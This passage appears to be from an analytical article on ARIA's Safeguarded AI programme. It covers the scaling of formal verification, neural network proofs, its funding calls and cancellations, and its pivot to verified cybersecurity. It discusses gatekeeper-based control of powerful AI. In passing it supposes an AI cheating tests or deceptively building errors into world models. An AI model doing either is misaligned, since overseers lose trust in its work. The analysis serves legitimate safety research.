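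Lahiri's central point is that only the user can say whether a specification is right. A national grid has millions of users, and they may disagree. Kolly and Segerie asked whether the parties to the specification would be countries, religions, companies or future generations, and how much weight each would get. Dalrymple proposed an algorithm to find a bargain between the parties, and suggested that citizens' assemblies or elected representatives could take part. But someone must decide who takes part and how much weight each party gets before the algorithm can start.

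ARIA's current thesis still expresses harm relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing, and it treats the choice of acceptable risk as an open research problem. Setting a limit for one system leaves open how much total risk is acceptable when many are deployed. Suppose a regulator accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance that a controller harms someone. If 1,000 operators each install one and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one controller does harm is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. The public might find that total unacceptable even if every proof were valid.

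A fair way to test specifications would be to have several teams specify the same system, then pay outsiders to find behaviour that meets a specification but that the people affected would reject. If outsiders kept finding such behaviour in systems as simple as Lahiri's list programs, there would be little reason to trust a specification for a power grid.

### Can proofs scale?

The best evidence that proof works on real software is seL4, the operating-system core that Tegmark and Omohundro cited. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the system had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and the team verified 7,500 of the lines of C. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for every verified line. The whole project, including design and new tools, took about 25 person-years. At that rate, a program with a million lines would take roughly 3,000 person-years.

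That figure is only a rough guide. Later projects can reuse the tools, but ARIA notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. seL4's *Fact Sheet* now puts the proofs at 1.3 million lines and reports no violations of the verified properties since 2009, which is an excellent record for any software.

DARPA's HACMS programme tested verified software in real vehicles. According to ARIA, components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security testers, even on a crewed helicopter. The trials show that proof can bring benefits outside the laboratory. But they were still tests, and they covered only the attacks that the testers tried. Resistance to hackers is also a much narrower property than safe flight, which depends on the engine, the weather and the pilot.

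Verified software still runs on physical machines, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into verified systems through hardware weaknesses. Dickson asked how anyone could know that a physical machine matched the one described in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Ammann proposed cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. ARIA's thesis still lists the problem as unsolved.

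Neural networks are harder to verify than ordinary programs. Hatfield-Dodds considers the weights of modern AI models "completely intractable to reason about", because even a small one has billions of parameters. Ammann largely agrees, but says that the approach does not depend on proofs about such models. It does need a proof about the controller, which can be much smaller.

Progress on smaller networks has been fast. Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. The gain came from a technique called branch and bound. A tiny network whose input x is between −1 and 1 can illustrate it. One neuron outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, another outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs.

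Suppose the specification requires the total to stay below 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, so a crude calculation that adds the two maximums gives a bound of 2, and the proof fails. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. When x is positive, the second neuron is 0, and when x is negative, the first is 0, so the total never exceeds 1 and the proof succeeds. With n such neurons there can be up to 2^n cases, and the verifier succeeds only if it can rule out most of them in large groups.

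The size of the network is only part of the difficulty, even if a million neurons may be enough for a controller. Many proofs about large networks concern small changes to a single input, such as whether slightly altering the pixels of a photograph can change the label the network gives it. A controller, however, acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Kolly and Segerie noted in 2023 that verification of systems trained by reinforcement learning was still limited to simple environments.

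Many proofs treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers. Hatfield-Dodds warns that the conclusions of such proofs may not apply to the network that actually runs.

ARIA now says it may not be tractable to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. It is pursuing "neural certificates" instead, in which AI trains a second network to serve as a barrier certificate. This makes a certificate easier to find. The checker still has to confirm that the certificate meets its conditions in every relevant state, so the second network must also be simple enough to verify.

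For ordinary software, AI has made proofs much easier to find. Lahiri describes several recent systems:

- VeriStruct (2026) verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules for storing data, including linked lists, hash maps and B-trees.
- 3DGen (2025) turned written descriptions of 20 standard network formats into verified programs for reading them.
- A system that trains on its own filtered specifications and proofs (2025) was 3.6 times as accurate at proving Rust programs correct as GPT-4o without special training.

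AI has also become better at proving mathematical statements. In early 2025 Ammann reported that the success rate of language models on miniF2F, a standard test of machine-checked proof, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. In November 2025 Dalrymple told ARIA that proof checkers would also help train better models, because a checker that requires correctness in every case is harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests.

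These results address much of the doubt about labour, but they don't address Dickson's objection. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs and argued that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. A mathematician usually starts with an exact statement to prove, but an engineer working on a grid has to produce that statement first, and a better proof-finder will prove a theorem about a faulty model as easily as one about a good model.

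AI may also help with the earlier work. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft world models and look for gaps in them, much as they now help programmers, with experts auditing the result. She does not want to automate the work fully, because a mistaken or deceptive AI could then build its errors into the model. The evidence so far is weaker than for proofs. Lahiri reports that AI-written specifications caught one in eight of a collection of real bugs in large Java projects, including some that an older tool had missed.

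By November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between pieces of critical infrastructure, as he told ARIA. This is sensible because a firewall handles data in exact formats and its designers do not have to model the weather or public behaviour. For the same reason, its success would be good evidence about how much work proofs take, but little evidence about world models. A controller for a small, isolated grid would better test the 2023 proposal, especially if engineers had to keep its proof up to date as equipment and demand changed.

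## Where the money went and why the plan changed

ARIA opened the first Safeguarded AI call for proposals on 11 April 2024. Over the next year it set out to fund a mathematical language, software for using it, a new organisation to develop the AI, and products for industries such as energy. It later cancelled the AI organisation and the second stage of the industrial products, and made cybersecurity the main application.

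### How ARIA chose projects

Experts inside and outside ARIA review each proposal, but the programme director chooses what to fund based on how well the projects fit together, and has to justify the choice internally. Anyone with a conflict of interest must stay out of the decision. More than half of a project's costs and staff time must normally be in the UK.

This lets a director assemble projects that depend on one another, which a committee ranking proposals one by one might not do. It also makes a programme depend heavily on one person's forecast of how a field will develop.

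ARIA limited the risk by funding work in stages. It initially funded the theory projects only until September 2025, and planned to decide in March of that year whether to continue. Teams building the software platform faced a "go/no-go" decision after 12 months. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), ARIA originally planned to issue the call for applications last, but moved it up to second after feedback so that future users could tell the toolmakers what they needed.

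Platform teams had to release their software under both the MIT and Apache 2 licences, which let anyone reuse and change it. ARIA hoped this software would eventually support a global system for checking whether AI complies with international rules, and rivals would be unlikely to trust tools they could not inspect. Applications teams could keep their intellectual property. The machine-learning work was to take place in a secure facility because ARIA thought the resulting AI could be misused.

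### The calls and their results

The technical areas in this table have their original numbers, except for cybersecurity, which belongs to the applications area that ARIA renumbered TA2 in May 2026.

| Call | Purpose | Planned sum | Awards | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory (TA1.1), April 2024 | A mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs | Up to £3.5m for the first year | 22 projects | 15 active and 7 closed in August 2026 |
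| Applications (TA3), first phase, August 2024 | Pilot projects in areas such as energy, transport and health | £5.4m | Nine teams | Planned to run until March 2026 |
| Applications (TA3), second phase | Products ready for use | £8.4m | None | Cancelled |
| Sociotechnical integration (TA1.4), 2024 | Ways to set acceptable risks and govern the technology | £3.4m | Six teams | Funded for up to 18 months; ARIA planned £1m for a second phase |
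| Platform and interfaces (TA1.2 and TA1.3), February 2025 | Software for storing, checking and editing models and proofs | £14.2m | Teams selected; ARIA planned 3–6 | ARIA later expanded its tooling work |
| Machine learning (TA2), first phase, April 2025 | Detailed plans for a new AI organisation | £1m | A handful of teams | Completed |
| Machine learning (TA2), second phase, June 2025 | The organisation itself | £18m | None | Cancelled; ARIA moved the money to tooling |
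| Cybersecurity (new TA2), May 2026 | Verified software that can resist attack | £20m | Not yet announced; ARIA planned 3–6 teams to build software and one to attack it | Open to more proposals |
| Opportunity seeds | Speculative research outside the programme | Up to £500,000 each | 15 projects | All listed as active |

These sums don't add up to a breakdown of how ARIA spent the £59m, because some are upper limits, the theory figure covers only one year, and the £18m meant for machine learning went to tooling instead. ARIA also gave two figures for the second phase of applications, £8.4m in the call's summary and £8.2m in its main text.

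### What the grants paid for

At least nine of the 22 theory projects that ARIA lists have titles that use terms from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures combine and translate into one another. A power grid, for example, involves continuous flows of electricity, software that acts in discrete steps, random faults and perhaps a neural network. Engineers usually describe each of these with different mathematics, and ARIA wants one language that can express and combine all the descriptions. In the ARIA thesis of May 2026, Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this language to the relational model of 1970, which led to the database language SQL.

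Two of the grant holders, David Jaz Myers and Matteo Capucci, work on building models of large systems from smaller parts. In April 2026 they published *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that keeps falling until a system settles, so finding one proves that the system is stable. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers prove a property of each part, assuming that its neighbours behave within certain limits.

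An invented grid with two regions shows why combining the parts is difficult. Suppose that at each step a disturbance in either region shrinks to half its size, but each region also picks up a quarter of its neighbour's disturbance. The total then falls by 25% per step, so it is a Lyapunov function for the whole grid. If each region picked up 60% of its neighbour's disturbance, the total would grow by 10% per step, even though each region would be stable on its own. A proof about each region is therefore useful only if it also bounds how much disturbance passes between them.

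Mirco Giacobbe's project at the University of Birmingham concerns "supermartingale certificates" for temporal logic, a precise language for statements about what happens over time. The certificate in the earlier grid example showed that a dangerous event was unlikely, but engineers may also want to prove that the grid will recover after a fault. Suppose the grid's distance from normal operation starts at 20, never goes below zero, and falls by at least 2 on average at each step until the grid recovers. Recovery then takes at most 10 steps on average. A checker only has to confirm the fall at each step, rather than simulate every possible recovery.

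ARIA also funded work other than this kind of mathematics. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams worked on applications. ARIA also chose six sociotechnical teams. In one of them, Markus Brill at the University of Warwick is studying how to combine people's differing preferences about safety. Another team, from Birmingham and the German research centre CISPA, is working on ways to verify an AI system's safety while protecting private information. Both projects address problems that better tools for finding proofs would not solve.

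The seeds range more widely across the research area that Dalrymple defined. The company Galois is building a large benchmark for software verification, the forecasting organisation Metaculus is working on automated risk calculations, and the research group Timaeus is applying a mathematical theory of learning to AI agents.

### Why ARIA cancelled the £18m award

The largest single award in the original plan was to go to the machine-learning organisation. ARIA wanted it to adapt leading AI models to write world models, reason about them, verify safety and train controllers. Whoever ran it would have needed strict rules on releasing the results, since ARIA thought the same abilities could do serious harm if misused.

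ARIA therefore intended to give the money to a single UK non-profit, which would also have had to raise at least £3.6m elsewhere. Companies and universities could take part only by setting up or partnering in a separate non-profit. Applicants had up to 10 pages for their research plans and up to 40 for questions about governance, security, funding and staff.

Shortly before the deadline of 1 October 2025, Dalrymple told Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select nobody. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI abilities, supported this impression. He now expected AI companies to soon produce many of the abilities the programme needed.

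The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple told ARIA it had not occurred to him that he could abandon the selection so late. He quickly agreed, and so did Ilan Gur, then chief executive. ARIA published this account on 28 November.

The staged funding worked as intended. ARIA had warned applicants in April that it might fund "zero teams", and it committed £1m to planning, then stopped rather than spend £18m on work it no longer thought necessary. The decision did hurt applicants, some of whom had spent months preparing.

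The non-profit was supposed to approve the requirements for the software platform and take over its code in 2027. Because of the cancellation, ARIA has had to look for another way to maintain the tools, and in May 2026 it still listed this as an open question.

### The new plan

Dalrymple wanted to broaden the tools' uses instead. ARIA had designed them mainly for AI that controls physical systems, but they would now also help people verify software and hardware, audit groups of AI agents and work with less formal knowledge. ARIA moved the £18m to this work.

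Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director by May 2026, when ARIA published her new programme thesis. Dalrymple had served about the usual term, so the handover alone is not evidence of a disagreement. The thesis describes a platform where large numbers of AI agents would work at once. Each agent would have its own copy of a model and could try different proofs without waiting for the others. A database would accept a new claim only with a valid proof, and if two agents' changes conflicted, it would identify the requirement they broke.

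The same month, ARIA invited proposals for verified security software. To show the threat from attackers, it noted that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Claude Mythos Preview had found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It argued that defenders who patch flaws one by one have to find all of them, while an attacker may need only one, and that defenders would remove whole classes of flaws at once if they could prove that a program never leaves its intended behaviour.

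One of ARIA's suggested projects is a verified controller for networks that use WireGuard, a system for encrypted connections between devices. The controller controls which devices can find and reach each other. The proof would have to show that only authorised devices get access, including after someone changes a key or removes a device. It would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the network issues identities correctly. An attacker who tricked a company into giving them a valid identity could therefore get in even if the proof were correct.

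ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue teams" to build such software and one "red team" to attack it. The teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and verification, one for attacks, and one for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. Each blue team would typically have two to four people and could spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, on average. Teams keep ownership of their software but must publish their specifications and proofs.

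The attacks matter because a proof cannot show that its specification is incomplete. A week is a short time to test three to five systems at once, although the red team can watch the software being built and prepare in advance. ARIA has not yet named the teams it chose in the first round. It still accepts proposals from blue teams and reviews them every quarter.

In August 2026 ARIA merged the whole research area into a broader one. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* describes the broader area as seeking the technology and institutions that would let "humans and machines thrive together". According to a note above Dalrymple's 2023 document, the merger affected no active funding, and the old remit continues in full for future programmes and seeds. The merger therefore changed much less than the cancellation had, but ARIA may still not fund another programme on the subject.

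### Could guaranteed systems arrive in time?

The original plan could work only if safe systems became useful before unconstrained AI became too dangerous, and if enough developers and governments agreed to use them. Even if everything had gone well, the programme would have produced only early examples. ARIA's "stretch goal" was for one operator, in a field such as energy or transport, to be using the technology by 2028.

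Faster AI progress makes proofs easier to find but leaves less time to put them to use. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, for which language models had to write programs and prove them correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean. These rates are high for models not specially adapted to the task. But the models started with finished specifications, and operators would still need time to write their own, test the results and replace existing equipment.

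When ARIA announced the change, it said that the pace of AI progress had "fundamentally altered our path" but that its conviction in the programme's vision "remains unchanged". ARIA adds in Ammann's thesis that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient.

This was arguably a sensible adaptation. Dalrymple had evidence that the £18m would buy abilities that others were about to develop, and he acted before ARIA awarded the money. AI had also made cyberattacks a more urgent problem. Verified software can be useful even if no government adopts the gatekeeper, because one company can install it without waiting for its rivals. Cybersecurity also gives faster feedback than a power grid, where a fair test might take years. And better tools for checking software could later help with physical systems, which ARIA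 still hopes to reach.

But the change is also a retreat from the original safety claim. The 2024 plan was meant to persuade the world that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper. A verified firewall protects its owner from some attacks, including attacks by AI, but does not restrict what an AI system does elsewhere. Accordingly, ARIA no longer says that it will develop "the safety standards we need for transformational AI" and now describes using AI agents to verify critical systems and make society more resilient.

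ARIA's reasoning in 2024 supports this reading. ARIA left verified software out of the applications call because AI researchers already considered such software possible and valuable, and ARIA exists to change what people think is possible. It also noted in the call that verified software needs only a simplified gatekeeper, whose world model is implicit in the logic of the specification. ARIA did plan a separate call open to this kind of work, so cybersecurity was not a complete reversal. It can also argue that verifying much larger programs with AI would be new. Even so, the cybersecurity work avoids much of the modelling problem that made the original proposal distinctive.

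AI companies also probably won't supply everything the cancelled organisation was meant to develop. They have strong commercial reasons to improve programming and mathematical reasoning, which both help with finding proofs. They have less reason to build world models that outsiders can audit, or controllers designed to be easy to verify. Dalrymple expected "many" of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's help, but some important ones may not.

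Relying on those companies also means giving up the safeguards ARIA had wanted. In June 2025, ARIA thought the technology was sensitive enough to require a non-profit with an independent mission and exceptional security. Under the new plan, commercial developers would supply much of the same technology under their own rules. Dalrymple hoped they would use ARIA's open tools to train better models. This could make AI-written software more reliable, but it could also speed up the general AI progress that had left too little time for the gatekeeper.

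Adoption remains difficult even for cybersecurity. Much critical infrastructure runs on old code and cannot easily be shut down for an upgrade, so ARIA favours components that operators can add to existing systems. It estimates that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide, based on the total cost of cyberattacks and an estimate that attacks on code alone account for 30–40% of it. A few verified components would capture only a small part of that value, and only where operators installed them.

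The decision to stop the £18m award looks right on the evidence Dalrymple had. ARIA's claim that the vision is unchanged is harder to accept. It holds only if the vision means using mathematics to make AI's work trustworthy, but the 2024 thesis promised a way to control powerful AI itself. ARIA is considering another applications call in 2027, which could bring back work on controllers for physical systems. But the programme ends in December 2027, so a team starting that year would have only months to build and test one.
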